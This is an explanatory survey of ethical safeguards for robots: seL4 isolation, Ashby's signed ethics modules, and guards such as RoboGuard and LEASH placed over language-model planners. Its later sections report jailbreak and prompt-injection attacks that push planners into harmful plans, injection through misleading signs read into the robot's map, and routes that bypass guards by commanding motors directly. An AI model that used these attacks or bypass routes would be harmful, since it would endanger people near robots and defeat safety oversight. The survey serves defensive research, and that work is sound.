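In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. An attacker within Bluetooth range could gain root access to the robot's operating system without touching the robot. The researchers said they had contacted Unitree in May and it stopped replying in July. After the disclosure, the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them to users.

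The Red Team received root access on the Little Bird too, but only to one virtual machine. On an ordinary Linux system, root access generally lets an intruder read, change or delete any file, including an ethics layer installed as ordinary software. Putting that layer beneath the planning modules wouldn't help if the intruder also had access beneath it.

### Verified kernels in robotics

DARPA says the HACMS tools have since gone into other military systems, including satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. *seL4 in Australia* (Heiser, Klein and Andronick, 2020) also discusses real-world deployments of the kernel. Cofer and colleagues (2022) describe a newer set of tools, BriefCASE, which they used to build a surveillance drone from a model of its architecture. BriefCASE can target seL4 and updates the certification evidence when the design changes.

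Most research robots still run ROS on Linux. Their makers could use the method Boeing used on the Little Bird. Klein and colleagues call it a "seismic security retrofit", after the strengthening of old buildings against earthquakes. Engineers first move the whole system into one virtual machine on top of seL4. This adds no security by itself, because a hacked module can still reach everything else in that virtual machine. They then split the system into several virtual machines with restricted connections between them, and rewrite the most critical parts to run directly on the kernel.

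For an ethical substrate, those critical parts would include the ethics layer and the motor drivers. If the drivers stayed inside Linux with the planning modules, an intruder in Linux could bypass the ethics layer and move the robot. Moving the drivers out of Linux is ordinary engineering work, but it requires their source code or enough documentation to write new ones, and a hospital that buys a finished robot may have neither.

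## Ashby's licensed ethics modules

seL4 can protect a robot's ethics layer from hostile software, but someone still has to supply the layer's rules. Mick Ashby, who has a background in computer science and AI, proposes that human-run authorities issue them as signed software modules. He also wants a law that makes robots use these modules. A robot without the right module would lose the ability to do whatever that module covers. He sets out the plan in *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020).

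For Ashby, a machine behaves ethically if it obeys the laws and rules of the society it works in. He sees no need for machines to resolve moral dilemmas, because lawmakers can do that in advance. If they decide that a runaway train must take the track where it will kill the fewest people, a programmer can encode that rule. Checking only against existing rules is simpler, but it would let through COLT's new drug, which no law yet forbids. Ashby accepts that such a machine might obey evil laws, such as those of Nazi Germany, and leaves that problem to politics.

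### A driver for each field of law

Each module covers one field, such as traffic rules, gun law, child care or drone flying. Ashby compares the modules to device drivers, the programs that let an operating system control a printer or a camera. His example is a robot that carries a gun and drives on roads. In an earlier conference version of the paper, also called *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems*, the robot also gives tax advice. It needs valid modules for the gun law, tax code and traffic rules of the place where it is working. If a module is missing, the robot automatically loses the corresponding capability.

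A robot may have to switch modules when it crosses a border. Suppose it has traffic and gun modules for two neighbouring countries but a tax module for only the first. When it drives into the second, it switches to the new traffic and gun rules, stops giving tax advice and keeps driving. Where national and state laws both apply, Ashby wants a fixed order of precedence between their modules. He suggests that designers could put the highest-level laws in hardware.

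Tax advice is harder to switch off than a gun or wheels. Software can cut the signal to a trigger or a motor, but the robot gives tax advice with the same speech software it uses to ask for directions, so a program would have to recognise tax advice in whatever the robot was about to say. Similarly, a care robot could make methamphetamine with the arms it uses to prepare medicine, so there would be no particular device to disable if it lacked a drug-law module.

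The comparison with drivers also hides the problem of enforcement. A printer can't work without its driver because the driver contains the instructions for sending it a page, but a gun-law module contains only law, so the gun can fire without it. Another component has to stop the gun from firing, such as a trigger controller that accepts only signed commands, and Ashby doesn't specify one.

### Nine conditions for an ethical regulator

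The modules are part of a broader theory about regulators, which are systems that control other systems. A regulator can be a robot's software, a company or a government agency. Ashby claims that nine conditions are necessary and sufficient for a regulator to be both effective and ethical:

- **Purpose:** goals in a clear order of priority.
- **Truth:** reliable information about the past and present.
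- **Variety:** enough possible actions to deal with whatever happens.
- **Predictability:** a model good enough to foresee the effects of those actions.
- **Intelligence:** the ability to choose the best action.
- **Influence:** a path by which the action reaches the thing under control.
- **Ethics:** rules in a clear order of priority, which rank above the goals and can veto any action.
- **Integrity:** protection of every part of the system against subversion.
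- **Transparency:** the ability to prove afterwards that the system followed its rules.

The first six conditions are enough for a regulator that only has to be effective. Ashby expresses effectiveness as the product of these six, each with a value from 0 to 1, so a single low value makes the whole product low. A robot with 0.9 for five conditions and 0.1 for truth would score 0.9⁵ × 0.1, or about 0.06. He doesn't think anyone can calculate meaningful values, and he uses the formula only to show how the conditions depend on one another. For an ethical regulator he replaces variety with (variety − ethics), because the rules remove some of the options. A company that cheats therefore has an advantage over one that doesn't, which is a good reason to make the modules compulsory.

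Ashby calls this a theorem, but it works better as a checklist. He argues that each condition is necessary by asking whether a regulator could do without it. He argues that the nine are sufficient because he knows of no system that needs a tenth, and says he would add one if somebody found it. To evaluate a design, he asks three questions about each condition, 27 in all: how it could fail or be subverted, how the designers could improve it, and whether it is adequate.

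Integrity matters most for an ethical substrate. Ashby requires the robot to resist tampering, detect intruders and authenticate its ethics modules cryptographically. Monitoring software must detect if the robot uses an invalid module or breaks a rule. If necessary, it preserves the evidence, alerts the manufacturer or the authorities, and puts the robot into a fail-safe mode.

A digital signature can show that a module came from the issuer and hasn't been changed since, but not that the robot is using the right module. A thief who feeds the robot a false satellite position could make it load the gun law of a more permissive country, and every signature would still be valid. The thief might also replace the monitoring software, unless something like secure boot protects it.

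Ashby also acknowledges that the regulator can't protect the pathways through which it acts, so it has to check for evidence that each action had its effect. If someone cuts the link to the brakes, the robot can detect that it isn't slowing down. If thieves connect their own computer to the motors, the regulator may detect that the wheels are turning without its command, but it can't stop them.

For transparency, Ashby recommends a secure record of the robot's decisions. He gives the example of a neural network that mistakes a boy leading a cow for a calf leading a man. If such a mistake caused an accident, investigators could see from the record that the robot's perception had failed rather than its rules, which would help engineers prevent another accident.

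### When the check is missing or invalid

A robot fails closed if it loses a capability when the module for it is missing. Winfield's 2018 fallback fails open, because the robot keeps running without its explicit ethics. Failing closed suits the gun and tax advice, which can normally wait, but it is harder to apply to a robot that is already moving. Ashby doesn't describe what his fail-safe mode does, but he says people might need a kill switch if the robot fails to enter it.

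Suppose the robot is driving at 100 kilometres an hour, or about 28 metres a second, when a memory fault corrupts its traffic module. If "driving" includes steering and braking, disabling driving leaves a heavy machine rolling out of control. Cutting the power and braking would be better, but gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared takes about 14 seconds and 193 metres, and the robot must steer throughout. It could also stop in a fast lane, where another vehicle might hit it.

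Failing open avoids the sudden stop, but the robot may break any traffic rule. Carrying on with the previous country's module isn't safe either. Traffic keeps left in Hong Kong and right in mainland China, so a robot that crossed with only the Hong Kong rules would drive on the wrong side. In a safer design, the robot would keep its steering, braking and obstacle avoidance working, leave the road at the first suitable place, and refuse to set off again. It can also check for the next module before it crosses a border, and stop if the module is missing.

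Suppose a hospital robot has lifted a patient off her bed when its care module becomes invalid. If it cuts power to its arms, it may drop her. If it locks its joints, she stays in the air, perhaps in pain or struggling to breathe, and a nurse may not be able to get her down. If it fails open, it can finish the lift, but a rogue module could make it carry her somewhere else.

A fixed routine could lower her slowly until something supports her weight. That works above the bed, but halfway between the bed and a wheelchair it would put her on the floor. There the robot might do better to hold her steady and call a nurse, who would need a manual release that works without the software.

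In both cases, the robot should refuse to start an action. If it has already started one, it should do only what is needed to reach a safe state. The routine for this mustn't depend on the invalid module or accept instructions from higher-level modules. Otherwise an attacker could corrupt the ethics module to make the robot switch to weaker rules. The routine should also be small enough to verify, like the Little Bird's geofence. An attacker could still use it to stop robots that people need, but couldn't use it to steer those robots.

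One of Ashby's cases shows that a safety function can do harm by continuing to run. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that relied on a single sensor and pushed the aircraft's nose down when the sensor indicated that the climb was too steep. MCAS activated wrongly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Ashby argues that his questions about truth could have exposed the weakness before the first crash. Software that compared two sensors and switched itself off when they disagreed would have failed open, leaving the pilots in control. That would have been better because trained people could take over, whereas a robot whose ethics check fails may have only a faulty planning module to fall back on.

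### One issuer for every robot

Ashby expects governments to publish their laws in a standard, computer-readable format, signed by an official authority. Robots from different manufacturers would then use identical modules. Legislation would force manufacturers to include the check, a requirement missing from the 2015 proposal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted the substrate to certify changes to other modules, whereas Ashby's authority certifies the rules themselves.

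Ashby also says the authority should send updates directly to every affected robot, as Microsoft does with Windows. His counterexample is Android, where Google left phone makers to issue updates and 87 per cent of devices were insecure in 2015. A hospital robot may outlast the company that made it, so it needs a source of corrections that doesn't depend on that company.

Standard modules would make it easier to assign blame. In Ashby's example, a self-driving car enters India and hits a cow to avoid a dog. If the car failed to switch to the Indian traffic module, the manufacturer might be liable. If it used the right module but the module gave cows too low a priority, the manufacturer would not be. In the conference version, Ashby suggested that the module's provider might then be liable, but he left this out in 2020. The conference version also had the car hit the cow to avoid a person rather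 than a dog, which raised the awkward possibility that a correct module would have made it hit the person.

The drawback is that the same mistake about cows would affect every self-driving car in India at once. If each manufacturer wrote its own rules, there would probably be more mistakes in total, but each would affect fewer cars. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. If a faulty ethics module went out the same way to robots that fail closed, every hospital that relied on them could lose them at the same time.

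A stolen signing key would be worse, since every robot would accept the thief's module as genuine. Ashby's rules include commands as well as prohibitions, so a forged module could order robots to act. As with the Ethical Layer, the damage would be smaller if the modules could only block actions.

The authority could also come under the influence of the companies it regulates, because it would probably need their technical knowledge to write the ethics modules. Ashby describes this danger in the Boeing case. The US Federal Aviation Administration knew about the single sensor in November 2018 but didn't ground the aircraft until after the second crash. It had long delegated some of its regulatory authority to Boeing employees. Ashby proposes that regulators should have to pass his 27 questions too.

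It would also have considerable power over what the law means. A traffic law may require drivers to take reasonable care, but a program needs something more exact, such as a minimum distance from the car in front. The chosen distance would apply to every robot in the country. Ashby says the authorities could be independent of the legislature if a government lacks the resources or commitment for the work, but then an unelected body would make these choices.

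The risks can be reduced. Ashby suggests that a non-profit organisation could start an open-source project to write the most urgent modules, which would let outsiders look for mistakes. In the conference version he adds that existing proof programs should be able to find some errors before release. They could detect two rules that contradict each other, but not a wrong priority assigned to a cow. The authority could also require signatures from two separate institutions, so that one stolen key wouldn't be enough.

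Another option is to release each update to one robot in a hundred for a week before sending it to the rest. This limits the harm from a bad update, but if the update corrects a dangerous rule, the other robots keep that rule for another week. The authority would need a faster procedure for emergencies, which an attacker would try to use.

With these precautions, issuing the modules centrally makes sense for traffic law, which is already the same for every driver in a country. It suits hospital care less well, because hospitals may reasonably differ on, for example, whether to let a robot lift a patient without a nurse present.

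### Later versions

Other researchers have published few responses, and Ashby has done most of the further development. A preprint of *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2019) preceded the 2020 paper. In *How to Apply the Ethical Regulator Theorem to Crises*, Ashby turns the nine conditions into questions for investigating a crisis, such as whether anyone has the job of receiving reports of violations and acting on them quickly. He also counts inaction as one of a regulator's possible actions, so a robot that holds a patient in the air because its module has failed could still be breaking a rule against letting people come to harm.

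Ashby later described how the check itself would work. In the version given in the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive's *Ethical Systems & Ethical Cybernetics*, on a website he built about his grandfather, the cybernetician Ross Ashby, an additional regulator supervises the robot's existing software:

1. It observes the action that the robot intends to take.
2. It obtains a prediction of the possible outcomes and their probabilities.
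3. It compares these with a model of acceptable behaviour.
4. If the outcome is unacceptable, it vetoes the action and the robot has to make a new plan.

This is close to an ethical substrate, but the prediction relies on the observations and model of the software being supervised. A rogue module that controlled that software could make it predict that driving into a crowd would hurt nobody, and the regulator would allow it. To prevent this, the regulator would need its own sensors and model. The designer would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, because almost every car journey carries some chance of a death, and vetoing any such chance would prevent the robot from driving.

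## Guards over language-model and learned planners

Ashby's plan needs rules that a program can apply exactly. Many newer robots get their plans from a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Nobody has written down the rules by which it plans. Given the request "Find me a place to sit", the model produces a list of calls to the robot's existing functions, such as driving to a region or inspecting an object. In the terms of the 2015 proposal, the model is a higher-level module.

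A language-model planner can turn rogue without any fault or tampering. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reports that malicious users can prompt these planners to produce dangerous plans, even on commercial robots. The 2015 check can't screen such a planner at installation because it needs a readable list of each module's knowledge and demands, which a neural network doesn't contain.

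Ordinary robot safety controls deal with forces, speeds and collisions, but not with what an action means in its setting. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) calls the first concern action safety and the second decision safety. A robot arm that puts a soft toy on a hot stove without bumping into anything can meet the requirements of action safety but still fail those of decision safety, because the toy may catch fire.

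### From a general rule to a constraint

Ravichandran and his colleagues built RoboGuard, a guard that sits between the planner and the software that drives the robot. It works in two stages, and the first uses a language model separate from the planner. Before the robot starts, the designer gives this model a few general rules, such as "do not harm anyone", and a list of the functions the robot can call. While the robot is working, the model also receives the robot's map, which is a network of regions the robot can drive to and objects it has detected, including people. The model is never given the user's request.

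The guard's model reasons in writing about what each rule requires in this particular place, then expresses the result in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of events. This logic adds operators to ordinary logic, including G ("always") and F ("now or at some later point"). A constraint only describes which sequences of actions are acceptable, so the guard can detect a violation by checking the plan, without deriving a contradiction.

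Suppose the hospital robot's map contains a corridor, a ward, an isolation ward and a fire exit. From the rules "stay out of hazardous areas" and "do not harm anyone", the model might produce two constraints, which have the same form as ones in the paper:

- G(¬goto(isolation_ward)): the robot never goes to the isolation ward.
- G(goto(fire_exit) → F(¬goto(fire_exit))): if the robot goes to the fire exit, it later does something else, so it doesn't block the exit.

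The second stage is conventional software. It converts the constraints into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as it reads the plan one action at a time. The automaton here needs only three states: "clear", "at the exit" and "violated". Once it enters "violated", it can never leave. A plan passes if the automaton finishes in "clear".

| Planned destinations | States after each step | Verdict |
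|---|---|---|
| Corridor, fire exit, ward | Clear, at the exit, clear | Passes |
| Corridor, fire exit | Clear, at the exit | Fails |
| Isolation ward, corridor | Violated, violated | Fails |

The second plan fails although no single step in it is forbidden. RoboGuard checks the whole plan before the robot moves, so unlike Schneider's step-by-step monitor, it can reject a plan in which the robot never leaves the exit. However, the formula covers only the robot's actions, not its position. If the robot drove to the fire exit and then sent the user a message, the plan would satisfy the formula because its last action would no longer be "go to the fire exit", even though the robot would still be standing there. A constraint on the robot's location would fix this.

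Ravichandran and colleagues describe the second stage as following the planner's proposal as far as safety allows, but the algorithm they print is cruder. It returns the plan unchanged if the plan satisfies the constraints, and otherwise returns the constraints in place of the plan. In the third example, it therefore discards the harmless trip to the corridor along with the forbidden visit. They simplified the algorithm from a method for reconciling many ranked specifications because they have only two, with safety ranked first.

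They also prove that the second stage never approves a plan that breaks the constraints, whatever the planner proposes. The automaton checks a plan in one step per action, so this stage always finishes, whereas a theorem prover can run forever. But the proof doesn't show that the constraints are right. If the first stage leaves the isolation ward out of the constraints, the second stage can approve a plan that sends the robot into it.

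### Attacks in simulation and on a real robot

The team tested RoboGuard with a planner called SPINE, and both used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as to block an emergency exit or drive into someone, and tried each version on three simulated maps, for 210 trials per condition. The maps came from real buildings and grounds, with objects added and removed at random. The guard's three rules covered privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas.

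| Condition | Unsafe plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Ready-made attack | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated attack, prepared against the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated attack that can see the guard's verdicts | – | 2.5% |
| Automated attack that can also see the guard's constraints and map | – | 5.2% |

The figures support the reported fall from 92 per cent to below 2.5 per cent only for attackers who prepared without knowing about the guard. Attackers who could see its inner workings succeeded more than twice as often.

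The physical tests used a Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. The automated attack succeeded with all 35 harmful requests without the guard and with none when the guard was in place. With only 35 requests, the guard's true failure rate could still be about 8 per cent, so this doesn't show that the guard works better in the real world than in simulation. The team attributed the difference to the harder situations they could create in simulation.

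The planner completed all of the safe tasks both with and without RoboGuard. However, there were only ten kinds of task for each setting, such as counting chairs or checking whether a door is closed, and few required the robot to approach anyone. In one example, the guard prevented collisions by barring the robot from any region with a person in it, and protected privacy by forbidding it to inspect anyone. These constraints would stop a hospital robot from taking medicine to a patient, even though they would allow it to count chairs.

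The designer can change the rules to suit the job. For a disaster-response robot, the team dropped the privacy rule and had the guard keep the robot out of first responders' way and away from hazards. The robot completed all the safe tasks, which included triaging injured people. The automated attack's success rate fell from 97.5 to 2.5 per cent.

Most of the protection depends on the stage that has no proof. On the office-building maps, attacks succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 12.8 per cent when the team stopped the guard's model from writing out its reasoning before producing constraints, and to 25.7 per cent with a setting that made the model's output more random.

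### What RoboGuard has to trust

The user's request never reaches the guard's model, so the user can't use it to influence that model. But the guard uses GPT-4o, the same model that wrote the bad plans, so the guard and the planner may make the same mistakes. Some of the failures involved objects with more than one use, such as a hammer, which can be a tool or a weapon. Misleading text could also reach the guard through the map. When the robot inspects an object, it queries a model that interprets images and can add the result to the map, so the guard might rely on false information from a sign on a door.

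Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map. In one of the Jackal tests, the user wanted the robot to find a person and collide with them, and the map was empty at first. The guard produced no constraints and let the robot explore. Once the robot had detected a person, the guard forbade it to drive to that person's location. The guard does not protect anyone the camera software misses.

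RoboGuard's design also assumes that the link to the motors is secure. It checks calls such as "go to the ward", which a standard ROS navigation package then converts into movement. Any other program that can send commands to that package bypasses the guard. RoboGuard therefore provides complete mediation for one planner's plans, while the ESR requires it for every action by every module.

Its tamper resistance is weaker still. In the most demanding test, the attacker could read the guard's constraints and map but couldn't change them. Someone with access to the robot's computer could edit the rules or delete the guard, and the robot would still drive. Isolation like seL4's would help against hostile software without requiring changes to the guard's design.

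RoboGuard improves on the 2015 check in one respect, because it needs no description of the planner and so a module can't evade it by falsely declaring that it has no obligations. It also intercepts requests such as "go to the isolation ward" before other software breaks them into motor commands. Because it works at this level, it can't detect what happens between one request and the next, such as whether the robot hits someone on the way.

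### A second opinion from a simulated home

Most guards have been tested only by their designers. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six guards on the same planner in a household simulator. They used 300 unsafe instructions, covering dangers such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, and attacked the planner in five ways. The table gives averages over the attacks, with GPT-4o as the planner. Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are neural classifiers trained to recognise unsafe content.

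| Guard | Unsafe episodes in which it never intervened | Unsafe episodes that ended in the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% |
| RoboGuard, text | 82.1% | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, checking the instruction, text | 40.0% | 20.1% |
| EMBGuard, checking the plan, text | 38.0% | 19.6% |
| EMBGuard, checking the plan, text and image | 66.2% | 31.2% |

RoboGuard halved the number of hazards here, a much smaller reduction than its designers reported. The difference probably comes from the tasks. A wheeled robot does harm mainly by going somewhere, which the guard can prevent by closing off a region. In a kitchen, harm is more likely to come from a combination of ordinary actions, such as putting something in a microwave and switching it on.

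Even the halving may overstate the guard's effect. The guard intervened in about 18 per cent of unsafe episodes, but the share that ended in the hazard fell by almost 24 percentage points, so some of the drop must have another cause, such as differences between the planner's runs.

Giving a guard the robot's camera image as well as the text consistently made it perform worse, which is surprising because many household dangers are visible only in the scene. Wang and colleagues suggest that adding an image can weaken the effect of the warning in the text. No guard in their comparison was best at all three of preventing harm, letting safe tasks through and running quickly. The guards that used a large language model for their checks added the most overhead, while purely rule-based ones added almost none.

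### A governor that reads the task description

*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* proposes a cheaper guard for robot arms. Its classifier is DistilBERT, a small language model. Aueaphum and Kuepon Aueawatthanaphisut, who designed the governor, trained it on the everyday-morality part of ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The governor reads a description of the task, and the classifier estimates the probability that it is unsafe, p. The governor then calculates a risk score:

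R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − m) + 0.2V

Here m is the larger of the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", and V is their variance. The arm carries out the task if R is below a threshold and otherwise moves to a safe pose. For a task with a 0.9 probability of being unsafe, R is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.16, or about 0.59.

The second and third terms are meant to account for the classifier's uncertainty, but with only two categories they don't affect the decision. R always rises with p, so the governor would approve and reject the same tasks if it used p alone with a corresponding threshold. The printed algorithm also contains no logical rules. Its only symbolic part is the comparison with the threshold.

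The classifier judged 2,782 descriptions that the designers had held back from training:

| Description | Classifier called it acceptable | Classifier called it unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unacceptable | 419 | 866 |

The filter was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a program that calls everything acceptable. It missed a third of the unacceptable cases. Its error on the training examples kept falling while its error on other examples rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75, a sign that it was memorising. It wrongly approved more descriptions than it wrongly rejected, which contradicts the designers' claim that its results fit the purpose of a conservative safety filter, since such a filter would stop too much.

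The evidence for using the governor on a robot is even weaker. The arm experiments used simulated task descriptions and no physical arm, and the classifier takes only text as input. If the instruction is to put a cup on a coaster, it can't detect a laptop in between. A malicious user's text also reaches the classifier directly, whereas RoboGuard shields its own model from such text. The results so far show that a small classifier can produce a risk score quickly enough to control an arm, but not that the score is good enough to rely on.

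### Checks during the action

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) criticises RoboGuard for filtering plans beforehand instead of governing the robot continuously, with ways to recover or undo a step. This is a little unfair to the Jackal tests, in which the guard checked each new plan as the map grew. The criticism still has some force, because a plan that is safe when the guard approves it can become dangerous a few seconds later.

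Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, deal with this by checking at three points:

1. The task gate judges the user's request together with the current camera images. It is the only gate that can end the task.
2. The action gate judges each action the planner proposes. If it refuses one, the planner has to look again and propose another.
3. The commit gate judges operations such as pouring or opening the gripper just before they happen, even in the middle of a longer action.

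The last gate is a good idea because a robot holding a phone over a bowl of water has done no damage until it lets go. Each approval covers only one task, action or operation, so the planner never has standing permission to move the robot. This resembles seL4's tokens, but the program that connects the planner to the robot enforces the approvals without kernel support.

Each gate queries a "decision model", which returns a safety score between 0 and 1 instead of text. Zhu and his colleagues first tried a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Luna, which took about 20 seconds per check. A task needed at least ten checks, so the robot would have spent more than three minutes per task waiting for results.

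They also built a benchmark, RoboRisk, with 92 tasks for a simulated arm and 13 for a physical one. Many involve no malice. In one, a cat jumps into the laundry basket as the robot is about to put a dumbbell in it. In another, the robot moves a pan that is being heated, and the user then asks the robot to put it in her hands.

Without LEASH, six leading models from 2026 had harm rates between 9 and 77 per cent, counting near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. With LEASH, the rate fell for every model, and four had no harmful runs on the physical arm. If each model tried each of the 13 physical tasks once, having no harmful runs would still be compatible with a true harm rate as high as about 20 per cent. The same team designed LEASH and the benchmark, and RoboGuard's results in the simulated home are another reason to wait for an outside test.

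LEASH treats more of its input as trustworthy than RoboGuard does. Its gates receive the user's request and the camera images, either of which can contain misleading text. The action gate's history covers only the last five actions, so in a long task it might approve handing over a pan taken off the stove six actions earlier. The planner and all three gates use the same written safety policy. This lets the planner avoid proposing things the gates will refuse, but an intruder who edits the policy changes every check at once.

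Some other recent guards address narrower problems. *SAGE* (2026) describes a gate that blocked 206 actions whose preconditions weren't met, such as putting something into a closed container. Most of these actions would have been mistakes with no ethical significance, so the count is little evidence of how the gate would handle COLT. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a gate checks the request against a library of hazards, and a "contract" then lists conditions that must stay true while the robot works. When the system met a hazardous task that the library didn't cover, it asked the user to add an entry, which is sensible if the user is a safety engineer but risky if the user is the attacker.

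*AuthGuard-R* (2026) checks whether each action belongs to a cryptographically authenticated mission, which the ESR does not do, and leaves physical safety to a separate gate. The mission check is needed because an attacker might make a hospital robot deliver medicine to the wrong room without breaking any safety rule. Unlike the HACMS helicopter's check on who had sent a command, it stops even a planner that is authorised to send requests from going beyond the mission. It would not stop a harmful mission that an authorised person has signed.

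### Rules inside the planner

Instead of adding a separate guard, designers can put the rules in the planner itself. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) work on "constitutions", written rules that steer a robot's model, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. To test models' judgement, they built ASIMOV, a benchmark of some 500,000 situations that draws on real scenes and hospital injury reports.

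A planner that applies the rules itself can use the goal, the conversation and the camera images to look for a safe way to do the job, where a guard might only refuse. But someone who gets the planner to produce a harmful plan may also get it to ignore the rules. In the RoboGuard tests, GPT-4o's own training made it refuse nearly all the plain harmful requests, yet under attack the unguarded planner carried out more than nine in ten.

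*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that developers must build safety into a general-purpose robot from the start and can't add it afterwards. That is a fair warning to anyone who plans to add a guard to an unsafe planner, since the guard has to understand the same situations as the planner. The paper also concedes that no set of defences will stop every new attack by a determined adversary, which is a reason to have a guard as well as built-in safety.

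Google DeepMind puts its most general safety rules in its planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which came out in July 2026. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) explain that a developer declares the robot's navigation functions and action models (neural networks that turn images and instructions directly into movements) as tools for the planner to call. The planner is supposed to enforce the safety constraints on those tools. In the company's tests, it halted a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls and asks for human help when it is unsure.

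Google DeepMind's documentation for a related action model, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), recommends three layers of safety rather than relying on the planner alone. A reasoning model handles the meaning of an action, low-level controllers handle collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware come last. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. It also says that stopping when a person approaches is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

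The lower layers have to be fast because the planner's timing is imprecise. When Hansen and Xu's team asked it to find the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 48 centimetres in that time.

In the 2015 terminology, this arrangement is close to Future 1. The lower layers prevent immediate physical harm, and only the planner checks whether an action makes sense. If someone got the planner to arrange a methamphetamine delivery, the controllers would keep the robot from bumping into people on the way but wouldn't stop the delivery. A developer could add a guard such as RoboGuard or LEASH between the planner and its tools without retraining the planner.

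Google DeepMind's terms currently rule out using its planner, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), in the hospital robot. In the planner's documentation, the company tells users not to use it for safety-critical work, including healthcare.
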